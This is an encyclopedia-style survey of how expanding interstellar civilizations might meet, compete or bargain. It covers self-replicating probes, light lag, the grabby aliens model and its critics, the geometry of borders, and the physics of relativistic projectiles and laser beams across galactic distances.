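# Conflict, Bargaining and Cooperation Between Expanding Interstellar Civilizations

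## What expanding civilizations are and why their encounters matter

An expanding civilization is a society that keeps settling new star systems or galaxies. Its members may be biological creatures, AI systems or a mixture of the two. Astronomers have found no sign of one, and humanity is far from becoming one. Its most distant spacecraft has covered less than a thousandth of the distance to the nearest star. But known physics does not appear to forbid such expansion, and if it starts in more than one place, the growing regions may eventually meet. Philosophers, physicists and economists have begun to ask whether the civilizations would then fight, threaten each other, trade or agree on a border. Similar questions arise for humanity's descendants, who could live so far apart that they become strangers to one another.

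### Why settling other stars looks physically possible

Most proposals for settling the stars rely on the self-replicating probe, a small craft that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds an industrial base and makes copies of itself. Because the probe builds with local material, the sender only has to launch the first few grams or tons.

In the best-known calculation, *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether humanity could one day launch probes at every galaxy still within reach. Their argument depends on two assumptions: people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever nature does, and machines will be able to take over any task that people can perform. They estimated the probe's size by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a tree that makes more acorns. A replicator of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, therefore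 seemed not unreasonable to them. They used a 500-ton design from 1980 as an upper bound.

The energy would come from the sun. Machines on Mercury would start with one square kilometer of solar panels, mine the planet, and launch the material into orbit as mirrors and collectors. The power from these collectors would speed up the mining. Even with a five-year lag between digging up material and drawing power from it, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four. The result would be a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that captures a large share of a star's light.

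Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, would then fire the probes, which need fuel only for stopping. Stopping is the hard part. The relativistic rocket equation is

Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

where Δv is the change in speed, c the speed of light, I a measure of how much push the fuel gives, and m₀ and m₁ the mass before and after the burn. The starting mass climbs steeply with speed. A fission rocket that stops 30 grams from half the speed of light starts at about 31 tons; from 80% of light speed it would have to start at 32 million tons. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each kind of rocket to a speed it could manage.

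| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Bright galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that the swarm puts all its power into the project. The paper's title comes from the launch time for the slowest of the light versions. A civilization with several stars could do the same with a small fraction of its power if it was willing to take longer.

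Armstrong and Sandberg identify two weak points in their own argument, rocket efficiency and dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits like a grenade, and they estimate that some 31 probes must be launched for one to survive the trip to the farthest galaxies. That number grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains, so ten times as much large dust would raise it to hundreds of trillions. Sandberg later said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that astronomers can see fine dust because it blocks light but know little about how much gravel drifts among it. Dust is much less dangerous to slower craft, so it casts more doubt on how fast and how far civilizations can expand than on whether they can expand at all.

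Armstrong and Sandberg argue that expansion requires only one willing group. Some groups would want to settle space for its own sake, and others would want to escape a dominant power, which might itself expand to stop them. Spreading out also insures against disaster. A civilization with no use for distant galaxies might still take them so that nobody else could turn their resources against it, though this precaution would look like aggression to other civilizations.

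### Distances and light lag

On November 18, 2026, 49 years after its launch, Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, according to *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* (Greenwood, 2026). A command from Earth now takes a day to arrive, and the reply takes another. This is an example of light lag, the delay that the speed of light imposes on seeing, signalling or striking across a distance. It lasts years between stars and millions of years between galaxies. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years wide. The figures below for the nearest star and for Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, use distances from the magazine Lightspeed.

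| From Earth to | Distance | Message and reply | Trip at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager 1 | 1 light-day | 2 days | 10 days |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.24 light years | 8.5 years | 42 years |
| A point one Milky Way's width away | 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 1 million years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 25 million years |

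These times would make any conversation slow, but they are short compared with the age of a galaxy, which may be ten billion years. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) cites an older estimate that self-reproducing probes travelling at a tenth of light speed could traverse the Milky Way in 500,000 years. That estimate fits probes that start near the center, since the flight alone would take twice as long from rim to rim.

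Light lag means that each side sees the other as it used to be and has less warning of its approach. Suppose a civilization starts D light years away and its frontier advances at a fraction f of light speed. Leaving aside the expansion of space, light from the start of its expansion arrives after D years and its probes arrive after D/f years, so the warning lasts D × (1/f − 1) years. If the civilization starts one billion light years away, a frontier moving at half of light speed gives a billion years of warning. At 99% of light speed, the warning shrinks to about ten million years, and the settlers have covered 99% of the distance by the time the first light arrives.

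Slow communication also makes diplomacy harder. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that one end of an intergalactic civilization could make a deal with aliens and the other end would hear of it a billion years later, perhaps after making a deal that contradicts it.

### How much energy, and how far

Researchers often rank such civilizations by the power they command, using a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Kardashev I civilization uses the energy that reaches its planet, a Kardashev II civilization the full output of its star, and a Kardashev III civilization the output of its galaxy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts these levels at about 2 × 10¹⁷, 4 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, less than a ten-thousandth of the first level. The launch program in *Eternity in six hours* needs the power of a civilization close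 to level II for only a few hours.

Many writers have added a fourth level for "the universe". Ord objects that no one could ever settle the whole universe, or even the part that telescopes can see. The expansion of space is speeding up, so the gaps between distant galaxies eventually grow faster than light can cross them. Light that leaves Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe. It holds around 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) describes the same boundary from the observer's side, as the event horizon. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure image, have already crossed it, so no one on Earth will ever see them as they are now.

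Cosmic expansion makes about three more galaxies unreachable every year. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies and a delay of a billion years about 20%. Ord concludes that a civilization has little reason to hurry if waiting makes it safer or wiser. But this calculation assumes that the universe is otherwise empty. An expanding rival can claim galaxies far faster than cosmic expansion puts them out of reach.

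The same geometry limits which civilizations can interact. Two civilizations that set out today can compete for the same galaxies only if they start within about 33 billion light years of each other, twice the affectable radius. They can exchange messages starting now only if they are within about 8.2 billion light years. Beyond that distance, a message sent now can still arrive, but no reply to an offer or demand can ever get back. In roughly 150 billion years, each gravitationally bound group of galaxies, including the Milky Way's group of 55, will have no further contact, hostile or friendly, with anyone outside it.

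All of this depends on the standard cosmological model, in which constant dark energy drives the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord stresses that rival models have not been ruled out. If the acceleration is not real or does not last, a civilization could travel without limit and, in a large enough universe, would eventually meet others, however rare they are.

### Why the travelers would probably be machines

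Most of this literature assumes that the settlers are AI systems or other machines. Sandberg gives mainly physical reasons for this in the 80,000 Hours interview. Fast travel favors small craft that can withstand enormous speed and heavy radiation. Ships that house generations of people need gigantic engines, and people who moved slowly from comet to comet would keep finding that robots had arrived first. Biological humans might still live around other stars if machines carried embryos or genetic instructions and raised the children on arrival.

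Naudé extends the point to aliens. If AI on Earth is going to outgrow its makers, and Earth is typical, then older civilizations have probably undergone the same change, and any advanced one that humanity meets will be artificial. This argument is weaker than the one about travel, because it generalizes from one planet where the change is not complete. The travel argument does not depend on such a forecast, since dust and radiation would endanger alien bodies as well as human ones.

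Machine settlers would differ from people in ways that matter for conflict. The philosopher William MacAskill describes several in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). Digital minds do not age and can copy themselves exactly. A government wanting to preserve a constitution forever could give an AI the goal of enforcing it, store copies in many places, and occasionally reload the original to check whether its successors' goals had drifted. Two powers could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way if each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to verify their goals. An AI successor might therefore be able to make credible promises and threats lasting a million years, which a human state cannot do.

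Researchers disagree about how uniform such a civilization would stay. Armstrong and Sandberg note that if probes fly straight to their targets, only one or two copying steps separate the home world from its farthest colony, which leaves little room for drift. Ord is less sure. He considers value drift over billions of years a danger on a par with extinction, and one that might split one civilization into several new ones. AI successors could therefore choose to work for stable goals, but their hardware alone would not guarantee stability.

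### What is at stake

Interest in these remote events comes largely from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Naudé quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that each century of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10³⁸ potential human lives, a figure that includes minds running on computers. If even a small part of that potential is real, nearly everything good or bad that will ever happen lies beyond Earth, and how civilizations treat each other could matter as much as whether humanity survives to be one of them. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that if intelligent life on Earth ended permanently, there would still be around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space.

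Comparisons of this kind use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an invented example, a peaceful settled future is worth +100, and a future in which conflict leads to mass cruelty is worth −1,000. If the cruel outcome has a probability of 5%, the expected value is 95 − 50, or +45. At 10%, it is 90 − 100, or −10. A modest change in the odds of a very bad encounter can therefore turn a prospect worth hoping for into one worth avoiding. The method is limited because nobody knows the probabilities, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much happiness would outweigh a given amount of misery.

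The cruel outcome is an example of a suffering risk (s-risk), a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. Interstellar conflict could pose such a risk because of the resources involved and because digital minds, if they can suffer, could do so in enormous numbers and for a very long time.

A common objection is that nothing people do now could influence events so far away, because the effects will fade. MacAskill replies that history has been so changeable partly because rulers die and their heirs want other things, and that AI could remove both causes within decades. Sandberg said in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview that all humans still live on or near one planet, and that once their descendants have scattered, it may be too late to agree on rules for everyone. These arguments apply more to humanity's conduct than to that of aliens, whose goals humans cannot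 change before contact.

### What a meeting could lead to

Two civilizations that learn of each other might keep apart. One could hide, stop short of the other's territory, or let cosmic expansion carry them out of each other's reach. War is the usual outcome in fiction, but it requires a motive. Sandberg's example for 80,000 Hours is a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and wants to take resources from a neighbor it believes is causing a great deal of suffering. He expects war to look likely at some scales of distance and unlikely at others, depending on whether attack or defense has the advantage.

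Extortion takes less force than conquest. One side commits to doing something the other would hate unless it gets a concession, and it chooses the threat based on the victim's values. Civilizations in different galaxies would probably trade knowledge, designs and promises about conduct, since matter is hard to ship and both sides have plenty. They could also divide the territory, by treaty or by leaving the border where their frontiers happened to meet. Or they could merge, for instance by building a joint successor whose goals give weight to what each wanted. These outcomes can overlap. A border treaty may hold only because both sides dread the war that would follow a breach, and an offer to merge may come from a civilization strong enough to force the merger.

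## When and where expanding civilizations would meet

Expanding civilizations can fight, extort or make border treaties with each other only if they meet. Whether humanity's descendants will meet another one depends on how often such civilizations appear, when they appear and how fast they spread. Since nobody has observed one, researchers infer these quantities mainly from when humanity appeared in cosmic history and from the apparent emptiness of the sky. The best-known attempt is *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), which estimates that humanity's descendants could meet another expanding civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

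### The grabby aliens model

Hanson and colleagues call a civilization "grabby" if it expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilization displaces it. No independent newcomer like humanity can arise inside its territory. Three numbers determine when and where grabby civilizations appear and meet: a power that sets how steeply their rate of appearance rises over time, a constant that sets how common they are, and their expansion speed.

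The power comes from the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Life had to pass through several essential steps on the way to intelligence, starting with its own origin. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter calls a step hard if the odds are against its happening in the time allowed. Suppose a hard step takes a years on average and a planet stays habitable for a much shorter time T. The chance of completing the step is then about T/a, and the chance of completing n hard steps in order is about

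P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! · a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ)

If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. The same mathematics applies to cancer, because a cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to become malignant. Researchers have confirmed that cancer follows the predicted timing.

The number of hard steps, n, can be estimated indirectly from the timing of Earth's history. In the model, on the few planets where evolution finishes within the habitable window of T years, each hard step takes T/(n + 1) years on average, regardless of its difficulty. The time remaining after the last step has the same average. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain, which implies about four hard steps. The 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply about twelve. Hanson and colleagues settle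 on a power of six, with a plausible range of three to twelve.

This power law makes humanity look unusually early. About 95% of stars outlive the sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all advanced life should arise on them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. With six hard steps, humanity would be among the earliest 11% even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years.

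Hanson and colleagues explain this earliness by proposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds it empty must have arrived before then. To estimate how common these civilizations are, they treat the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. Humanity need not become one for its date to count, as long as it has some chance of doing so at a time and place that are not unusual.

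If expanding civilizations exist, the fact that we see none suggests that they expand quickly. In the simulations, they control a third to a half of the universe, on average, when a new civilization begins. If their frontiers moved slowly, light from their territories would arrive long before the settlers, and most new civilizations would see altered regions that looked larger than the full moon. If the frontiers move at nearly the speed of light, the settlers arrive soon after the light, so few places can see them but have not yet been settled. Hanson and colleagues therefore consider speeds below a third of light speed very unlikely and favor speeds above half.

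Their simulation scatters up to 100 million possible starting points through space and time, deletes each one that an earlier civilization would already have reached, and rescales the rest to match the date when humanity appeared. They conclude that expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies if they stop where they meet. At the galaxy density they assume, a cube containing that many galaxies would be about 370 million to 2.5 billion light years on each side.

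The time before a civilization first meets a neighbor varies widely. With six hard steps and expansion at half of light speed, the middle half of civilizations have their first meeting between 490 million and 2.2 billion years after they begin. With a power of twelve and expansion at three quarters of light speed, the range is 190 to 880 million years. In either case, one civilization in a hundred meets a neighbor in less than 20 million years.

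Expanding civilizations would meet between galaxies. Unless more than 10,000 civilizations never expand for each one that does, we should not expect the Milky Way to have had even one earlier civilization of any kind.

### Why there may be no one to meet

Critics have attacked the model's argument from earliness more than any other part. The physicist S. Jay Olson had already modeled expanding civilizations without the hard-steps power law, and in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) found that humanity would be only slightly earlier than average in a universe with no expanders. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills and colleagues argue from the joint history of Earth's surface and its life that beings like humans were a more probable outcome than the model implies. If they are right,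 a deadline is no longer needed to explain humanity's date. But intelligent life would then be more common, and it would be harder to explain why no one has arrived.

Olson's method survives without the hard steps. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) treats civilizations like bubbles that form at random in a liquid and grow until they fill it. The share of space still free at time t is

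g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) · V(t′, t) dt′]

where f is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear per unit of volume and V is the volume that one of them fills between t′ and t. The integral is the number of civilizations that one would expect to have reached a given spot by now, and the exponential is the chance that none has.

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how much of the universe expanding civilizations would fill, given a starting date, an expansion speed and a constant rate at which expansions begin. If expansion could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and runs at a tenth of light speed, half the universe is full today if one galaxy in a million has ever launched an expansion. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough. The change from empty to full is abrupt. By Kipping's formula, a rate ten times higher than the half-full rate fills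 99.9% of the universe, and a rate ten times lower fills only 7%. Estimates of how often life arises differ by far more than a factor of a hundred, so without a further argument, it would take some luck for the true rate to fall between these two. Outside that range, the universe is either so empty that humanity has no neighbors or so full that there is almost no room for humanity.

One such argument comes from anthropic reasoning, which asks what people should infer from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people should reason as if they were a random pick from all possible observers, which favors worlds with many observers like them. Kipping finds that SIA favors a universe about 63% full, where civilizations arise often but have not yet crowded out newcomers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random pick only from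 the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called the reference class. The fact that humans exist is then weak evidence of how full the universe is.

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) compared the two assumptions in a much more detailed model. Cook assigned ranges to eight uncertain quantities, including the number of hard steps, the longest time a planet stays habitable and the speed of expansion, and then updated on when humanity appeared, Earth's age and the lack of visible alien civilizations. With SIA, the chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe falls below 0.1%. With SSA and the reference class that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use, the chance is 64–92%, depending on how common Cook initially assumed life to be. Cook therefore did not replicate their conclusion under their own assumption.

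Cook attributes the disagreement to Hanson and colleagues switching reference classes. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable about as long, but they call humanity early by comparing it with civilizations on all planets, including those around stars that last for trillions of years. Humanity would not be especially early if they used the narrower group throughout. If they used the wider group throughout, humanity's date would itself be evidence that hard steps are few or that long-lived stars have no habitable planets. Much therefore depends on whether planets around red dwarfs, the dimmest and longest-lived stars, are habitable. When Cook assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, with flat ranges for the other quantities, the SSA chance of being alone fell to 40–59%.

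Where Cook does find neighbors, they are about as far off as Hanson and colleagues suggest. In the scenario that best fits the evidence, about 7,000 expanding civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe and spread at 80% of light speed. They already hold 22% of that volume, and the median time until one becomes visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years. The chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in 20 million. In another of Cook's scenarios, only about 150 arise, and the median wait is 20 billion years.

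Cook's SIA result agrees with an earlier anthropic analysis by Lukas Finnveden (2019). On that approach, humanity's descendants would on average be first to reach only about 5% of the space they can reach, and would find the rest already settled.

Without SIA, expanding civilizations may well never meet. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replaced single best guesses about the origin of life and intelligence with the full range of scientific uncertainty, and found a large probability that there is little or no alien life. Cook began from a similar range. Whether one concludes that we almost certainly have neighbors or that we are probably alone therefore depends mostly on the anthropic assumption, and philosophers have not agreed on which to use.

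The evidence from the empty sky can also be disputed. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a civilization could expand without the conspicuous changes that Hanson and colleagues assume. Hanson and colleagues accept that if the changes are subtle, today's observations no longer set a minimum expansion speed, and they suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky. A lower speed would not change the meeting times in their model, but civilizations would start closer together. At a tenth of light speed instead of half, the average distance between starting points would be one-fifth as long, and each civilization would end up with 1/125 as many galaxies.

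### The shape of a border

Suppose civilizations A and B begin a distance D apart and both expand at speed v. If they begin on the same date, they reach each point midway between them together, and the border is a flat plane. If B begins τ years later, A has a head start of vτ, and the border consists of the points that are farther from A than from B by exactly that amount:

(distance to A) − (distance to B) = vτ

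This surface is one half of a hyperboloid and curves like a bowl around B, the latecomer. On the line between the two home worlds, A advances (D + vτ)/2 and B advances (D − vτ)/2. B can still expand away from A, within a cone that covers a fraction (1 − vτ/D)/2 of all directions. If vτ is at least D, A's settlers reach B's home world by the time B would start expanding.

Suppose civilizations A and B have home worlds one billion light years apart, and B starts expanding 500 million years after A. If we ignore the expansion of space and assume that A is visible from the moment it begins to expand, the encounter depends on expansion speed as follows.

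| Speed of both frontiers (share of light speed) | A's advance at contact (million light years) | B's advance at contact (million light years) | Contact, after B's start | B's frontier first sees A | B's home world first sees A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 625 | 375 | 750 million years | 417 million years before contact | 250 million years before contact |
| 80% | 700 | 300 | 375 million years | 97 million years before contact | 125 million years after contact |
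| 99% | 747.5 | 252.5 | 255 million years | 3.8 million years before contact | 245 million years after contact |

If both civilizations expand at 99% of light speed, B's outermost settlers see the first sign of A when the two frontiers are about 7.5 million light years apart and closing at nearly twice the speed of light. The first sign of A reaches B's home world 245 million years after the frontiers have met. The settlers would therefore have to carry any policy toward neighbors with them from the start.

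The expansion of space changes how long civilizations take to meet, but not the shapes of the borders between them. Hanson and colleagues measure position on a grid that stretches with space, and time on a clock rescaled to match. In these coordinates, light and steadily advancing frontiers keep a constant speed, so the formulas still hold. With many civilizations, the territories form a mosaic in which the earliest civilizations tend to have the largest territories and latecomers fill the gaps. The model assumes nothing about what happens after contact. Whether the borders stay put depends partly on whether civilizations can defend them.

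A lasting difference in speed matters more than a small difference in starting date. If two civilizations start a billion light years apart and both expand at half of light speed, a delay of a million years reduces the later one's advance along the line between them by only 250,000 light years. Expanding 10% more slowly than its neighbor would reduce a civilization's advance by 26 million light years, and the faster one could also begin to surround it.

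### Who arrives at the frontier

Speed also affects which settlers would meet another civilization. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modeled colonization as a series of hops. Settlers land near a star, build up a colony, and launch "seeds" toward stars farther out. They choose how long to stay, how many seeds to launch, and how fast and how far to send them. Hanson argues that if nobody can enforce property rights over unsettled stars, only the lineages that sustain the highest average speed will remain near the leading edge.

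In a hypothetical example, two lineages both travel at half of light speed in hops of 10 light years, so each flight takes 20 years. The first stops for 20 years at each star to turn everything it can into new seeds, so it averages a quarter of light speed. The second stops for 180 years to build a society worth living in, so it averages a twentieth. The first lineage covers 100,000 light years 1.6 million years sooner than the second and takes all the new territory. This can happen without anyone in either lineage wanting it, as long as descendants inherit their ancestors' habits. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson adds that the same competition could favor ever faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys.

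The civilization at a border may therefore differ from the one that began the expansion. A neighbor might learn from old light that A's founders were patient and peaceful, and then meet settlers whose ancestors had expanded faster than everyone with those traits. These settlers might have few resources left for anything except the next launch.

How far this selection goes depends on the method of travel. Selection needs many generations of hops, and Sandberg notes in *Space races* that long-range settlement involves few. It would therefore be very weak with the direct flights that he and Armstrong proposed. Coordination would also weaken it. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate their behavior during a crucial era. They would have to coordinate early, before settlers scatter beyond the reach of any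 common authority.

Selection might also have little effect on a civilization's interior. On a mailing list in 1998, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that regions would concentrate their resources on their borders, so the space behind the frontier might remain relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said that only a worked-out model could settle the question. If Dai was right, a single civilization could have a slow, contented core and a frontier selected for speed, and its neighbors would have to deal with the frontier first.

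## Weapons that work across interstellar distances

Leaving aside speculative physics such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space itself, an expanding civilization could attack a neighbor with a fast projectile, a beam of light, or a craft that stops at the far end and builds what it needs there. The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares all three in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) by imagining a war between a Kardashev III civilization in the Milky Way and another in the neighboring Andromeda galaxy. Millidge is not a physicist and warns readers to expect mistakes. Some of the figures do need correcting, which changes part of the comparison.

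### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile needs no warhead, because its own motion carries more energy than a nuclear bomb of the same mass. The idea goes back at least to Pellegrino and Zebrowski's novel *The Killing Star* (1995), in which a storm of "relativistic bombs" wipes out every inhabited surface in the solar system. The kinetic energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − β²)

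where m is the projectile's mass, c the speed of light and β the projectile's speed as a fraction of c. At 90% of light speed γ is 2.29, so each kilogram carries about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, or 28 megatons of TNT. A one-ton projectile carries 28 gigatons. For comparison, Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, cites an estimate of 6.5 gigatons for all the world's nuclear weapons.

As with an approaching frontier, a target that sees the launch has a warning of

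d(1/β − 1)

years, where d is the distance in light years.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Energy per kilogram (joules) | Megatons per kilogram | Warning from 10 light years | Warning from 2.5 million light years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.11 | 90 years | 22.5 million years |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 | 10 years | 2.5 million years |
| 90% | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 28 | 1.1 years | 280,000 years |
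| 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 131 | 37 days | 25,000 years |

Millidge estimates that a target would have 250,000 years of warning if a projectile were launched from Andromeda at 90% of light speed. The warning would actually be about 280,000 years, because the projectile still has 250,000 light years to travel when the light from its launch arrives.

A civilization that has enclosed its star could easily supply the energy for a launch. Accelerating a one-ton projectile to 90% of light speed takes at least as much energy as humanity uses in two months, but the sun emits that much in 0.3 microseconds. The projectile doesn't need to carry fuel if the sender pushes it from home with a laser. Lubin (2015) proposed an orbiting laser array, meant to boil the surface off dangerous asteroids, that could also drive small spacecraft to mildly relativistic speeds. If the projectile carries a perfect mirror,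 reaching 90% of light speed takes only about 30% more laser energy than the projectile's final kinetic energy. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity would take far more energy, roughly 10³² joules, which is the kinetic energy of an asteroid about 9 kilometers across at the same speed. The sun emits that much in almost three days.

A smaller projectile may break up before it reaches the ground. About ten tons of air lie above each square meter of Earth, so a one-ton slug would run into roughly its own mass of air and probably release most of its energy in the atmosphere, as a flash and a shock wave.

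Dust could wear the projectile down on the way, though the best calculations are for much lighter and slower craft. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) studied a gram-scale probe flying to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, at 20% of light speed. Each dust grain vaporizes a small crater, and together the grains remove about half a millimeter from the front of the probe, or up to about 1.5 millimeters if the gas and dust are as dense as measurements allow. A single grain wider than 0.015 millimeters would destroy the probe, but such grains appear to be very rare. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) uses the same erosion estimate and calculates that dust would hit a probe flying edge-on at this speed every 3.2 seconds on average.

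At 90% of light speed, each grain carries about 63 times as much energy as at 20%. If the damage grows in proportion, as in Hoang and colleagues' model, a projectile would lose roughly 3 to 10 centimeters of its length on the way to Alpha Centauri, or one to two meters per hundred light years. A long rod could survive that loss. But the extrapolation is shaky because, according to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020), no theory describes how a grain strikes a solid at such speeds, and no laboratory can accelerate grains enough to test it. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) puts the safe limit inside a galaxy at γ = 1.3, about 64% of light speed, because faster collisions between protons start to create new particles. That limit presumably matters more to crews and electronics than to a solid metal projectile.

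Space between galaxies is much emptier than space between stars. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) puts its density at about one particle per ten cubic meters. At that density, a projectile from Andromeda would sweep up less gas in 2.5 million light years than a probe would on its way to Alpha Centauri. Most of the wear would occur inside the target's galaxy.

The target may also miss the launch. Millidge expects an attacker to hide it in the ordinary noise of a galaxy's industry and to keep the projectile cold and dark. With today's instruments, defenders could first see the projectile very late. Korhonen considers a probe like Daedalus, a starship that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, heading for Earth at 12% of light speed. A telescope as good as Hubble might detect its heat when it was 10 to 20 times as far away as the sun (10 to 20 astronomical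 units, or AU). The probe would hit 12 to 24 hours later with the energy of 145 gigatons of TNT. A faster projectile would leave less time. If defenders first saw one at Neptune's distance, moving at 90% of light speed, it would arrive 28 minutes later.

A fast projectile has trouble staying cold inside a galaxy because the gas it hits heats it. Hoang and colleagues calculate the temperature of a probe's front by balancing the heat from gas impacts against the heat that the surface radiates. For a projectile moving at 90% of light speed through gas as thin as that near the sun, the same method gives a front temperature of about 740 kelvin (470 °C) if the front face radiates all the heat. The Doppler effect would make the projectile look more than four times as hot to an observer straight ahead. Between galaxies, its front would stay at about 23 kelvin. A defender with good telescopes would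 therefore have its best chance of spotting the glow in the last stretch of the flight.

Radar also works better on an approaching object. In simulations by Garner, Lakhtakia and colleagues (2017), reported in *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed*, the peak radar echo from a model spacecraft was many orders of magnitude stronger when the craft was approaching than when it was receding. Yurtsever and Wilkinson suggest looking for cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space, that has bounced off a very fast craft and shifted in frequency.

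Unlike a beam, a projectile can correct its course, and it has to, because even small forces add up over interstellar distances. Hoang and colleagues calculate that interstellar magnetic fields would bend the path of a fully charged gram-scale probe into an arc with a radius of about 490 light years. At the distance of Alpha Centauri, that arc would put the probe some 1,200 AU off a straight line, though they call the deflection negligible. The paths of heavier projectiles bend less. Early corrections can be small, since a sideways speed of about 5 meters per second moves the point of impact by one AU in a thousand years. But the sensors that guide the projectile must face forward, which exposes them to dust and to the defender's lasers.

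The same arithmetic can help defenders, who only have to make the projectile miss. Suppose they first see it one light-hour away, between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, coming at 90% of light speed. It will hit in 400 seconds. A laser beam fired at once meets it after 190 seconds, which leaves 210 seconds to push it aside by the radius of the Earth. That takes a sideways speed of 30 kilometers per second. If they see it one light year away and fire just as quickly, 3.5 meters per second is enough. Millidge's claim that a slight nudge is enough therefore holds only if defenders see the projectile early and the nudge, or the laser's heat, disables its steering. A projectile that could still steer would correct its course.

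### Beams

A beam gives no warning at all, because nothing can outrun light to announce it. Millidge imagines the Dyson swarms of a whole galaxy firing lasers at one spot. Almost nothing between galaxies would absorb the light, but every beam spreads as it travels. For a circular aperture (the width of the laser array or mirror that sends out the light), the radius of the spot at the target is

r = 1.22λL/D

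where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the diameter of the aperture.

Millidge writes that apertures "thousands of kilometers across" could focus a beam from Andromeda onto a target of a few hundred kilometers. They could not. For green light with a wavelength of 500 nanometers, a spot 300 kilometers in radius requires

D = 1.22 × (5 × 10⁻⁷ m) × (2.4 × 10²² m) / (3 × 10⁵ m) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁰ m

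or about 0.3 AU, most of the way from the sun to Mercury. The essay's own figure for telescopes points to the same answer. It says that resolving one kilometer in Andromeda would take a telescope array about 100 AU wide, and a spot 300 times as large needs an array 300 times narrower.

A laser array is also harder to build than a telescope array of the same width. A telescope array can consist of a few small mirrors far apart, but a laser array with gaps like that would send most of its power outside the central spot. The emitters therefore have to fill most of the 0.3 AU, and they also have to stay in phase to within a fraction of a wavelength. Shorter wavelengths would help, since ultraviolet light at 50 nanometers needs an aperture only a tenth as wide.

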